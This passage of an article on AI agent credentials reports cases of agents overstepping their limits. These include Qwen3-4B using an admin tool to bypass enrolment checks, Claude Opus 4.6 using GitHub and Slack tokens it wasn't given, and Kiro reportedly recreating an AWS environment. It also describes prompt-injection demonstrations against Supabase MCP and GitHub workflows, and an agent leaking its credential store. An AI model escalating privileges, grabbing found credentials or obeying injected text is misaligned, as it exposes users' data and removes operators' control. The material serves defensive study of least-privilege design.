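| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% |

Many of these choices came after an error. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios (9.7%). In 5 of them, about 1% of all scenarios, it chose a high-privilege tool first, before any error. In 13 it had already tried one low-privilege tool, and in 35 it had tried two.

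Yang and colleagues conclude that failures make agents escalate. The test only partly supports this, because errors also create the opportunity to escalate, since an agent whose first call succeeds has no reason to choose another tool. But the agents could have retried, and often they didn't. In one scenario, a user asked Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error message saying that the service was momentarily unreachable and that the agent should retry. Qwen3-4B instead used an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks.

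Real services don't fail on every first call, so the rates show how often agents overreach after a failure, not how often they do so in everyday work. The test may also be harder than real use because the researchers kept words such as "dangerous" and "recommended" out of the tool descriptions, whereas a real administrator's tool may carry a warning.

The study is about tools, but the credential behind a tool determines whether a bad choice has any effect. If the agent's token had lacked admin rights, the override in the staging example would have failed with a 403 error.

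#### Instructions and training

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to change the models' behaviour. The simplest was to add a security principle to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Under this principle, the model should prefer tools with few privileges and retry at the same privilege level before escalating. Three small Qwen models then chose over-privileged tools less often, but the effect weakened as low-privilege calls failed.

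Existing safety training didn't reliably help either. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its harmfulness score on a standard test from 41.9% to 6.7%, yet its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, another small model, the rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This mismatch makes sense, since a request to enrol a student is harmless and the agent has no reason to refuse it.

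Training models specifically to prefer low-privilege tools worked better. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples, then practised with rewards. A model earned 1 point for completing a task with low-privilege tools alone and lost 1 for using a high-privilege tool too early, with small adjustments for efficiency. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. After training, Qwen3-4B still made over-privileged choices in 39.7% of scenarios, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 18.9%.

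Even the best of these rates is too high to justify leaving the credential unrestricted. The practice scenarios also followed the same pattern as the test, one error and then success, so a model could do well by learning to try everything twice. The results don't show what a model would do if a service stayed down for hours.

### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro played a part in a disruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The service reportedly stopped working for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page.

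The Financial Times reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays both this claim and Amazon's denial. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes. Gizmodo reports that this time Kiro received the unusually broad permissions of the engineer it was working with, so it could make the change without approval.

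Amazon attributes the disruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. In another statement, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company says Kiro asks for authorization by default but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both involve excessive permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same change, but that explains only why the change was possible, not the decision to make it. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say what Kiro did or what the role permitted, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault was the agent's.

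Amazon employees told the Financial Times that this was at least the second disruption involving the company's AI tools, while Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since Gizmodo reports that the earlier incident didn't affect any AWS service that customers use.

Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the disruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A reviewer may now catch a bad change before it takes effect, but review alone doesn't reduce the permissions that come with an engineer's role.

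### Models that use credentials they come across

Kiro reportedly had its engineer's permissions from the start. An agent can also gain permissions while it works, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file. Model developers have seen similar behaviour in their own tests.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes a report on each major model's abilities and safety tests, called a system card, when it releases the model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operates a computer, though not enough to affect the decision to release it. Anthropic also warned in the card that the model sometimes took risky actions without first asking permission, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*.

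A separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the same model describes "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In one example given by The American Bazaar, the model used a GitHub access token that wasn't its own. In another, it found a Slack token in its environment and used it to interact with systems it wasn't supposed to access.

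None of this involved an attacker. The model found a credential that would help it complete its task. Opus 4.6 also powered the PocketOS agent, although that agent ran inside Cursor, a different product with its own instructions.

Later models seem to do such things less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In a test of destructive actions on production systems, the model failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. Neither figure is specifically about found credentials. Even a rate of 0.01% would produce 100 cases in a million responses.

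Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals, according to Anthropic's system card.

An agent that looks for other credentials can exceed the scope of its assigned token. Its access then depends on every credential it can read and what each one permits.

### Injected text and a broad token

To misuse an agent's access, an attacker needs a way to get text to the model. On GitHub this is easy because anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project. *GitInject* (2026) describes agents that read such text while holding a token for the repository and permission to run commands.

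Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of leak. In the two cases below, both demonstrations by security researchers, the agent had at least one of the three only because its access was broader than the task required.

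#### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts databases, many of them for small applications by solo developers. In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis built a test application on Supabase with a customer support system.

1. An attacker, posing as a customer, submits a support message that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server.
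3. The agent reads the message and follows the instructions. It retrieves private data from elsewhere in the database.
4. The agent writes the data into the support conversation, where the attacker can read it.

Supabase databases can use row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may see. Under those rules, the attacker's own account couldn't have read the private data, but the MCP server connected as `service_role`, a role that bypasses them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that MCP itself doesn't bypass row-level security, while acknowledging that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. That distinction is accurate, but the agent could still read the private data.

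As Willison points out, read-only access would have stopped this attack at step 4, because the agent could not have written to the conversation. Listing tickets requires no write access, so the developer would have lost nothing. But a read-only agent could still retrieve the private data and might send it out through another tool, such as a web browser. A credential that could read only the tickets would have stopped the attack earlier, because the agent could not have retrieved the private data.

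Supabase already offered a read-only mode and recommended it. In its current instructions for the server, it also recommends limiting access to one project and warns that the server can otherwise reach every project in the organisation. The company's dashboard fills in both settings automatically, but the sample configuration at the top of the instructions contains neither, so a developer who copies it gets a server that isn't restricted to reading or to one project.

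Supabase also tried telling the model to ignore commands in query results. This lowered the risk but didn't eliminate it, and the company now advises against connecting agents to production data. In September 2025, it said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

#### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets developers describe repository chores in ordinary language, and an AI agent then carries them out, for example by answering new issues. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed an attack it named GitLost on one such workflow.

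The workflow ran whenever someone was assigned to an issue. It read the issue and posted a comment in reply, and it had access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma's researchers posted an issue disguised as a request from a sales executive in a public repository. The agent fetched a README file from a private repository and published it in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got past them by rewording their instructions.

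Reports differ on who was at fault. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats it as a flaw in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured.

GitHub's documentation partly supports the second view. By default, the agent has read-only permissions and receives none of the repository's stored secrets. A workflow can read other repositories only if its author has configured a personal access token, so whoever set up the workflow Noma tested had probably given it one. Still, the builder was not to blame for the model's failure to recognise the attack, and the designers of a product that reads strangers' messages have to expect some of those messages to be hostile.

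Limiting the agent to the public repository would have prevented the leak. An agent that only answers issues there doesn't need to read private code. Its author can leave out the extra token, or use the setting described in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, which lists the repositories an agent may access. In June 2026, a month before Noma's disclosure, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that these workflows could run on GitHub's built-in token. That removes one reason to store a long-lived token, but a workflow that has to read several repositories still needs one.

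GitHub can also filter what the agent reads. For public repositories, the current default hides text written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. A workflow that answers questions from the public has to turn this filter off, so the filter gives the least protection to agents that strangers can easily reach.

#### Why one restriction doesn't fit both

Read-only access and a limit on resources sound like two versions of the same precaution, but each would have stopped only one of these attacks:

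| | Supabase | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Elsewhere in the same database | In another repository |
| Way out | A support conversation | A public comment |
| Would read-only access to the data have helped? | Yes, the agent couldn't have written to the conversation | No, it only needed to read the private repository |
| Would a limit to one project or repository have helped? | No, the tickets and the private data were in the same project | Yes, the private file would have been out of reach |

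A builder has to trace the path from the private data to the attacker and find a permission on it that the task doesn't need. Sometimes the task needs every permission on that path. If an agent has to consult private code to answer public questions, any restriction that prevented the leak would also stop the agent from doing its job, so something else has to check the answer before the agent posts it.

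### An agent that gave its credentials away

In theft, the attacker gets the credential itself, most simply when the agent hands it over. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes a test at Okta in which an agent did so without anyone asking.

The researchers used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users often allow to read files and run commands on their computers. They set up a mock website for a pie business, with a form that asked for an email address and other routine details, and told the agent to fill it in. The agent put its entire credential store in the email field: email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub personal access tokens. Its system prompt mentioned a tool it could use to manage credentials, but contained no instruction to reveal any.

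The test used dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions. A business would be unlikely to choose it for an agent that handles passwords. Kirk and Daly don't say how many times they ran the test, so their result shows that this can happen but not how often.

Their tests with stronger models are more relevant to ordinary deployments, although these required an attacker. In one, the researchers assumed that someone had taken over the Telegram account through which a user controlled OpenClaw, and that the agent had full access to the user's computer. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, avoided showing an OAuth token in the chat but displayed it in a window on the computer's screen. After a reset cleared its memory of this, it took a screenshot that showed the token and sent it to the chat.

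In another test, an agent gave out a Gmail account's refresh token, then immediately warned the user to revoke it. Agents running on Claude models often refused suspicious requests and became more cautious after repeated attempts. Okta has a commercial reason to emphasise the failures, but its basic point holds however often they occur, because an agent can't disclose a secret it could never read.

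### The Salesloft Drift theft

The theft of Drift's tokens in 2025 affected many companies at once. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by Salesloft. Its customers connected it to services such as Salesforce through OAuth, and Salesloft held the resulting tokens.

Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client advisory from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. That figure was an upper estimate at the time, not a count of confirmed victims, but SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread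 Data Theft Campaign* (2025) also reports hundreds of affected accounts.

As in the Railway breach, the attackers obtained credentials from a company that stored them for its customers. They didn't need to trick Drift's model or find a flaw in Salesforce, and they could have stolen tokens from an ordinary sales program in the same way. The theft is evidence that collecting many customers' tokens in one place is dangerous, but it isn't evidence about how AI agents behave.

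All three properties of the tokens contributed to the damage. An attacker who had broken into Salesloft could read them, and customers could do little about that. They were also long-lived. If the attackers took them by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. OAuth didn't prevent this, because the attackers stole refresh tokens too.

The credentials' scope determined what the attackers could copy. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes queries for customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. A chat agent for sales teams plausibly needs some of these records, but its need to export them in bulk is less obvious.

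The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, these tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and to no others in the same company. The same break-in therefore exposed a few Google Workspace mailboxes but large parts of many companies' Salesforce customer databases. The number of customers using each integration may account for some of the difference.

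The harm could also spread beyond what the tokens permitted. The attackers searched the copied records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe that the attackers' main aim was to collect such credentials. If a customer had pasted a cloud key into a support request, an attacker who could read the support case could use the key to take control of that customer's cloud account.

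On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. This ended the attackers' access there but didn't disable any keys they had found in the stolen records. Each affected company had to search its own data for those keys and replace them one by one.

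## Why the practice persists

Borrowed and shared keys were still common in late 2026, after most of these incidents had become public. Postman, which makes tools for building and testing APIs, surveyed 8,953 developers, architects and executives for its 2026 report on the state of APIs. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, 39.7% hadn't worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents, 30.1% let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, and 22.1% kept agents' credentials in environment variables or `.env` files. Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn’t caught up with agents already running* also reports the first two findings.

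Only 25.1% of the organisations had agents calling APIs in production, so many of the 39.7% may not have needed an answer yet. For the same reason, the rate of credential sharing may be higher than 30.1% among companies that run agents. Neither article gives how many people answered each question. Postman also has a commercial interest in the subject. In September it released Passport, a product that lets agents call APIs without holding the real credential (Help Net Security, *Postman Passport controls API access without exposing credentials*, 2026).

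### An existing key works immediately

The engineer who built the shop's refund agent already had a payment key on her laptop that she could use without further setup. To get one that permitted only refunds, she would have had to find out which permission a refund needs, create the key or ask an administrator for it, store it and test it.

Approval can take much longer than the technical work. In *Enterprises*, Chehab (2026) writes that Postman had to deal with its own credential sprawl when it began building agents, and that Passport cut onboarding for new engineers from weeks to hours. The company is promoting its own product, and onboarding involves more than keys. But even a wait of a few days gives an engineer a good reason to borrow a key.

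Some builders don't know they have a choice. Itamar Apelblat of Token Security told Help Net Security that business users typically know about passwords and API keys, but that most don't understand OAuth. If a studio offers these builders both an API key and OAuth, the API key is the familiar option.

Employers add to the pressure. Between 26 May and 3 June 2026, 1Password, which sells password managers and access controls, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees at US companies with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. In *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, Atwell (2026) reports that 65% of the developers said their companies expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so.

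### The builder saves time and others carry the risk

In Apelblat's words, "the deployment pressure is immediate and the security cost is delayed." An engineer who gives an agent her own key has a working prototype the same afternoon. If the key leaks a year later, her company loses money and its security team has to investigate, and by then she may work in another department.

Often a broad key never causes any harm. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) observes that many organisations haven't yet had a security incident linked to weak control of AI identities, and that knowing about a weakness doesn't always lead to a fix. Delinea sells software to control privileged access, so it has an interest in companies acting sooner. Still, a team whose broad key has caused no trouble for a year has little evidence to give a manager who asks why replacing it is worth a week's work.

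It is also unclear who would take the blame. 1Password asked who is held accountable in practice for what an agent does:

- 24% of respondents named the leaders of the team or department;
- 19% named the person using the agent;
- 17% named the company's leadership;
- 13% named the security team;
- 5% named the agent itself.

Sixty-five percent of respondents thought responsibility should lie with someone other than the party they had named. Jason Meller of 1Password argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorised the agent's access is responsible, regardless of who typed the prompts. That rule would shift the risk back to the person who chose the key.

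Few companies seem to hold a particular person responsible after an incident with an agent. Gravitee, which sells a platform for managing agents, surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK. In its report *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), 58% reported having to revoke an agent's access during a live incident. Afterwards, only 25% held a named person responsible, and 17% changed nothing.

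### A refused call looks like a broken product

Suppose the shop had given its agent a key that permits only refunds for single orders. A customer asks for her money back on a subscription. The payment service returns a 403 error, the agent apologises and says it can't help, and the customer complains. The team then adds the missing permission. With a key that permits everything, the refund goes through, and nobody notices the permissions the agent didn't need.

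Users report missing permissions but rarely report surplus ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a finding that excess authority persists because the people and programs that hold it never use most of it. A key adjusted only in response to complaints therefore tends to gain permissions over time.

The builder could start with a narrow key and have the agent ask a person whenever it needs more access, but the agent would then interrupt someone each time it needed a permission the builder hadn't predicted. The same paper cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users approved them without thinking. But someone who approves nearly every request will be tempted to approve them all in advance. Token Security writes that users often end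 up approving all actions automatically, though it gives no figure.

Other builders want a narrow credential and can't get one. Railway, for example, seems to have offered no token that could manage domains but not delete storage. Okta's *Securing agentic AI* points out that OAuth lets a service set scopes for the application as well as for the user, but only 5% of the Security Copilot plugins Okta examined supported OAuth. A customer who installs one of the others has to use the login method its developer chose.

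### Keys outlive the agents they were made for

Many agents begin as experiments, and an experiment seldom has a formal end. People stop using the agent, but its key goes on working.

Token Security found that nobody had used 65.4% of its customers' agentic chatbots since their creation, yet their access was still active. The company doesn't publish the number of chatbots or their ages, so some may have been only a few days old. The danger with an unused chatbot is that someone steals its credential or finds the chatbot and starts using it, since it can't make mistakes or obey injected instructions while idle. Of all the agentic chatbots Token Security found, 28.8% were open to the whole organisation, although the company doesn't say how many of those were unused.

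Few companies have a procedure for switching agents off. In Postman's survey, 9% had a process for retiring an agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a figure of 21%, based on 418 survey responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security paid for that survey and helped write the questions. The two surveys reached different kinds of staff, who may also have understood "process" differently, so the gap between 9% and 21% is weak evidence of change over the year. In the past year, 82% of the Alliance's respondents had discovered an agent they didn't know about, and a retirement process can't cover an agent until someone finds it.

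A company may also review an agent without reviewing its credentials. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials*, Roy Katmor of the identity company Orchid describes an onboarding agent connected to personnel records, payroll and several other systems. The company has approved the agent and the studio that runs it, but its usual review doesn't cover the accounts and tokens behind the agent's connections. Someone who approved Alice's assistant this way would know that it answers questions about holidays, but might never learn that it logs in as Alice.

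### Replacing a shared key can break other systems

To replace a key safely, a team has to create a new one, find every program that uses the old one, update each program, and then revoke the old key. Any program the team misses will fail. The shop's engineer had used her key in several scripts before she put it in the agent, and she may not remember all of them.

1Password asked all 1,000 respondents which problems their companies had experienced with non-human identities, meaning the accounts and keys that programs use. These were some of the answers:

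| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Outages, disruptions or delays, for example from expired or revoked credentials | 38% |
| Credentials not replaced, or left active longer than intended | 34% |
| A security incident or breach from overprivileged identities | 27% |

More respondents reported trouble from credentials that had stopped working than from credentials that permitted too much. A team that judges by experience may see replacing a key as riskier than keeping it. But the table counts how many people reported each problem and does not measure severity. A breach could expose every customer record, which is far worse than the hour's delay to a report that an expired key might cause.

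One network administrator in the survey described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. Finding the cause took a long time because the company had almost no records of what its non-human accounts did. Poor records also make people reluctant to revoke keys, since they can't be sure what else will stop working.

This reluctance becomes a problem in an emergency. Only 6% of the organisations in Gravitee's survey could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Gravitee doesn't give the reasons, but a team that must first work out which other programs depend on the agent's key will be slower than one that can delete it immediately.

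### Better-organised companies share credentials too

Postman's survey suggests that good engineering practice doesn't solve the problem. Postman calls a company "API-first" if it designs the API before the software around it. According to Help Net Security, these companies more often know which agents they run, put someone in charge of each and give each its own identity. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that aren't API-first at all.

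The likeliest explanation is that API-first companies have more agents. A company without agents has none that could share a credential. Combining the figures from Help Net Security and ITmedia gives this comparison:

| | Fully API-first | Not API-first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in production | 43.2% | 16.7% | 2.6 |
| Agents share ordinary credentials | 43.2% | 23.0% | 1.9 |
| Narrowly scoped credentials defined for agents | 28.4% | 11.4% | 2.5 |

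API-first companies are ahead on all three measures, but their lead is smaller in sharing credentials than in running agents. Among companies that run agents, sharing may therefore be no more common, or even less common, at the API-first ones. The comparison is rough because some companies share credentials with agents that aren't yet in production. Some in the second column must do so, since more of them share credentials than have agents in production.

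The table lists 43.2% twice. Help Net Security gives it for credential sharing, and ITmedia gives it for agents in production. Under30CEO's *API First Companies Lead the Race to Serve AI Agents* supports ITmedia, with rounded figures of 43% and 17%. The match could be a coincidence, but Help Net Security may have copied the wrong number.

The survey's overall result makes the sharing figure at least plausible. Of the organisations sampled, 17.7% were fully API-first and 27.9% weren't API-first. For the overall sharing rate to be 30.1%, about 29.5% of the remaining organisations would have to share credentials, which falls between the other two groups' rates of 23.0% and 43.2%. This assumes that everyone answered the question.

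Postman's researchers warn that the survey shows correlation, not causation. They add that the API-first group contains more executives and directors, whose understanding of their teams' practices may differ from what the teams do. A director may know that the company has a policy of separate identities but not that one team launched its agent with an old key. A company can also use scoped credentials for its newer agents and shared ones for the rest.

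### Are developers careless, or do defaults decide?

In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers said they grant agents persistent access to systems or credentials, meaning access that continues after the task is over. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had had a security incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities.

Both figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look. An agent that answers customers all day needs access all day, and the 40% doesn't show how broad the access was. The 33% covers every kind of non-human identity, including service accounts for ordinary software, so some of the incidents may not have involved agents. It is also a share of people, not companies, so two colleagues could have reported the same breach.

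Carelessness or ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause, since security staff in 1Password's survey did no better than developers. Of the IT and security staff, 26% said they write credentials directly into code, scripts or configuration files, compared with 24% of the developers. They were also more likely to send credentials to teammates through Slack, email or similar tools, by 27% to 20%. They may handle more credentials, and the group includes general IT workers. Even so, training alone doesn't seem to prevent the habit.

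Of all respondents, 64% used a mixture of secure and insecure methods, so most of this group evidently knew a safer way. Atwell attributes the mixture to cumbersome security procedures and employers who want code quickly. Meller, whose company promises to sell easy security, concludes that "the secure thing has to become the easy thing."

There is good evidence that defaults matter. Unit 42 examined broad cloud roles that agents received without any decision by their builders, and Railway conceded that its easiest route led to a token with too much access. But defaults don't explain every case. Copilot Studio's connectors default to each user's own credentials, yet Duffy switched them to his own because his colleagues had no ServiceNow accounts.

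Builders probably keep a default unless it stops them from finishing the job. If so, a narrow default would prevent accidental cases, such as PocketOS's token, but would have little effect on people like Duffy, who need another way to give colleagues limited access. None of these surveys tested this by comparing builders' choices before and after a service changed its default.

Carelessness still accounts for some cases, as when a team reads AWS's warning about its automatically created roles and launches an agent with one anyway.

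### When a static key is a reasonable choice

Sometimes the easy option is good enough. Suppose a company builds an agent that looks up public information through a web search service. The service charges for each search and offers only API keys. The company creates a key for this agent alone, with no access to company data, and sets a spending limit of $50 a month. If a thief copies the key and nobody notices for three months, the company loses at most $150. Setting up separate logins for 200 employees, if the service allowed it, would cost far more in staff time.

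A monthly spending limit only works if the service stops accepting requests once the company reaches it. Some services merely send a warning, so the bill can keep growing. But with a firm limit, a thief or an agent stuck in a loop can use up the month's allowance and leave everyone else without the tool. The agent also needs its own key, so that the company can revoke it without breaking anything else.

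A read-only key can still expose data. Alice's token could have been read-only and still given Bob the salary figures, so such a key is safe only if the data behind it is of low value to anyone who might reach it. The risk also depends on the agent's other tools. A key for a service that fetches web pages gives no access to private data, but an agent that also reads private files could leak their contents by including them in the address of a page it requests from an attacker's website.

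Token Security assigns its lowest risk level to agents that have read-only access, a narrow task, and a person who starts and approves each action. It adds that agents gradually leave this category as users connect more services and relax the approvals. A key that was sensible at launch may therefore need replacing when someone adds a second tool.

Many agents can write as well as read from the start. Under30CEO reports that just over half of the tool calls agents made through Postman's own MCP server created or changed something. Token Security found that 41% of agentic chatbots with access to external tools had both read and write permission. A static key is harder to justify for such an agent, but it can be reasonable if the changes are minor and easy to undo. For example, an attacker with a key that can only post messages in one internal chat channel could publish a misleading message,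 but colleagues would see it and could delete it.

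## Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach

A builder who can't get a key with fewer permissions can still keep the one she has away from the agent. In the online shop's refund tool, the model asked for a refund, and the shop's program then attached the payment key. For agents that write their own commands, a trusted component called a credential broker does the same, adding the secret to outgoing requests so that the agent never holds it.

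### One request through a broker

Suppose the shop runs a coding agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the machine's other programs, and asks it to test the connection to the payment service.

1. Before the agent starts, the team gives the broker the real key and the only host it is for, `api.payments.example`.
2. The sandbox starts with a meaningless placeholder in `PAYMENT_API_KEY`.
3. The model writes a command that requests a list of recent refunds, with `$PAYMENT_API_KEY` in the header. The shell fills in the placeholder.
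4. The broker intercepts the request and checks that its destination matches the host stored with the key.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the payment service.
6. The payment service answers, and the broker passes the response back to the agent.

If the model runs `env`, the output shows only the placeholder. The model could even paste that output into a public bug report, since the placeholder is useless outside the sandbox.

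The request at step 4 would normally be encrypted, so the broker needs a way to decrypt it. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* how the hosting company Vercel does this. Its firewall creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it. The firewall can then decrypt the request, add the key, and open a new encrypted connection to the service.

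Other brokers don't need a placeholder. In the vault that Kenney and colleagues tested, the agent's code receives a list of connections and names the one it wants. Cloudflare (2026) lets the agent send a plain request, and the builder's code adds the key outside the sandbox. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a stricter broker that offers the agent a restricted set of actions, including some on remote machines. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it but doesn't report results yet.

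### Where the broker has to run

A broker protects the key only if the agent can't read the broker's memory, files or settings. *Agent Authenticator* lists four recurring failures. One is running safeguards inside the agent's process, where text that takes over the agent can take over the safeguards too. Vercel therefore runs its firewall on the host machine, outside the sandbox, so that even a program with full control of the sandbox can't switch it off.

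*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for agents in healthcare that puts the broker in a separate container beside each agent. An earlier audit there had found keys in shell profiles, `.env` files and configuration files that any user could read. With the broker, an attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through it but can't copy the keys.

A broker on a developer's laptop gives weaker protection if the agent runs there too. Varlock makes a broker that can start Claude Code with placeholders instead of keys. Varlock's *Credential proxy* warns that the broker and the agent run as the same user, so a determined agent could start a process the broker doesn't monitor and fetch the secrets from wherever the developer keeps them. Varlock recommends adding a sandbox.

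An agent may also bypass the broker, for example by running a program that ignores the proxy settings. That program gets no working key, because only the broker can supply one. It could still send out other data, so the sandbox's network rules matter even when the key is safe.

The broker also becomes a target. An attacker who breaks into a broker that serves many customers may be able to take all their keys at once, as happened with Railway's stored variables. Docker's broker for coding agents reduces this risk by keeping the keys on the developer's own machine, outside the sandbox.

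### One secret, one destination

If the broker replaced the placeholder in every request, an attacker could steal the key by injecting an instruction that tells the agent to send the placeholder to the attacker's server. The broker would replace it with the real key on the way out. The team therefore has to make sure the broker inserts each key only in requests to the service it belongs to.

The check also has to cover the connection the broker actually makes. The security blog joe-b-security (2026) describes a broker that does this. The agent's program names a target and a secret, and the broker checks that they match. It then connects to the domain stored with the secret instead of the one in the request, so even a mismatched request that passed the check couldn't send the key elsewhere.

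A key sent to the right host can still become public if the broker puts it in the wrong part of the request. Suppose an injected instruction tells an agent to post its GitHub placeholder as a comment on a public issue. A broker that replaces placeholders anywhere in the request would put the real token in the comment. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that avoids this by adding each key in a single header and blocking requests that contain the key or placeholder anywhere else, as long as the broker can read the traffic.

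#### Redirects

A service can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the program to try another address. If the broker follows the redirect with the key still attached, the new host receives the key. The broker should instead return the redirect to the agent and check any follow-up request as it would a new one. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, when a team limits network access to listed hosts, a redirect's destination needs its own entry on the list.

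#### Error messages and other responses

The real key can also come back in a response. Some services have debugging pages that repeat the headers they received, and error messages may do the same. Varlock's broker searches responses for the key and replaces it with the placeholder, but only in uncompressed text of up to 2 MB, and only if the key appears exactly as stored. The agent can ask the service for a compressed response, which the broker passes on without searching. Varlock therefore advises developers to tie a key only to hosts they trust not to return it.

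Some services are designed to exchange a program's stored key for a session token, a second secret that the program uses for later requests. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that this token arrives in the sandbox unmasked. It advises builders to perform the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

### How Anthropic's and Vercel's brokers differ

Anthropic and Vercel both offer brokers for agents in hosted sandboxes. Anthropic's broker is part of Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, and was in beta when Anthropic wrote the documentation. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, updated on 16 September 2026, describes a broker for sandboxes in which customers can run any agent.

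| | Anthropic | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox contains | A placeholder in an environment variable | Neither key nor placeholder |
| Where the key can go | Listed hosts, or any host if the builder selects "unrestricted" | Domains the builder names, including patterns such as `*.github.com` |
| Finer limits | Request headers, the body or both | The request's path, method, query and headers |
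| A request outside the rule | Goes out with the placeholder unchanged | Goes out without the key, if the domain is allowed |
| Documented gaps | Programs that sign requests with the key or check its format | Connections to Postgres databases |

Anthropic's default is broader than it needs to be. If the builder doesn't specify a location, the broker replaces the placeholder in both the headers and the body of a request. Anthropic describes headers as the narrower choice, since agents often build the body from the material they are working with. A builder who doesn't need the key in the body should turn off replacement there.

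Vercel can restrict what the agent does with a key as well as where it sends it. This policy, adapted from an example in Vercel's documentation, allows only refund requests:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "api.payments.example": [
      {
        "match": { "path": { "exact": "/refunds" }, "method": ["POST"] },
        "transform": [{ "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer dummy-key" } }]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
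    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule adds the key to refund requests, and the second rejects all other requests. Without the second rule, those requests would still reach the payment service, but without the key. Rules like these work less well when a service accepts every operation at one address and reads the operation's name from the request body, because a refund and a deletion then have the same path.

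The two designs also differ when an attacker supplies his own key. Suppose an injected instruction tells the agent to upload a customer list to an approved storage service using the attacker's key. Vercel's firewall replaces the authentication header, so the list would go to the company's account. Anthropic describes replacing only the placeholder, so a request with the attacker's key would presumably go out unchanged and put the list in his account.

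#### OpenAI's vaults

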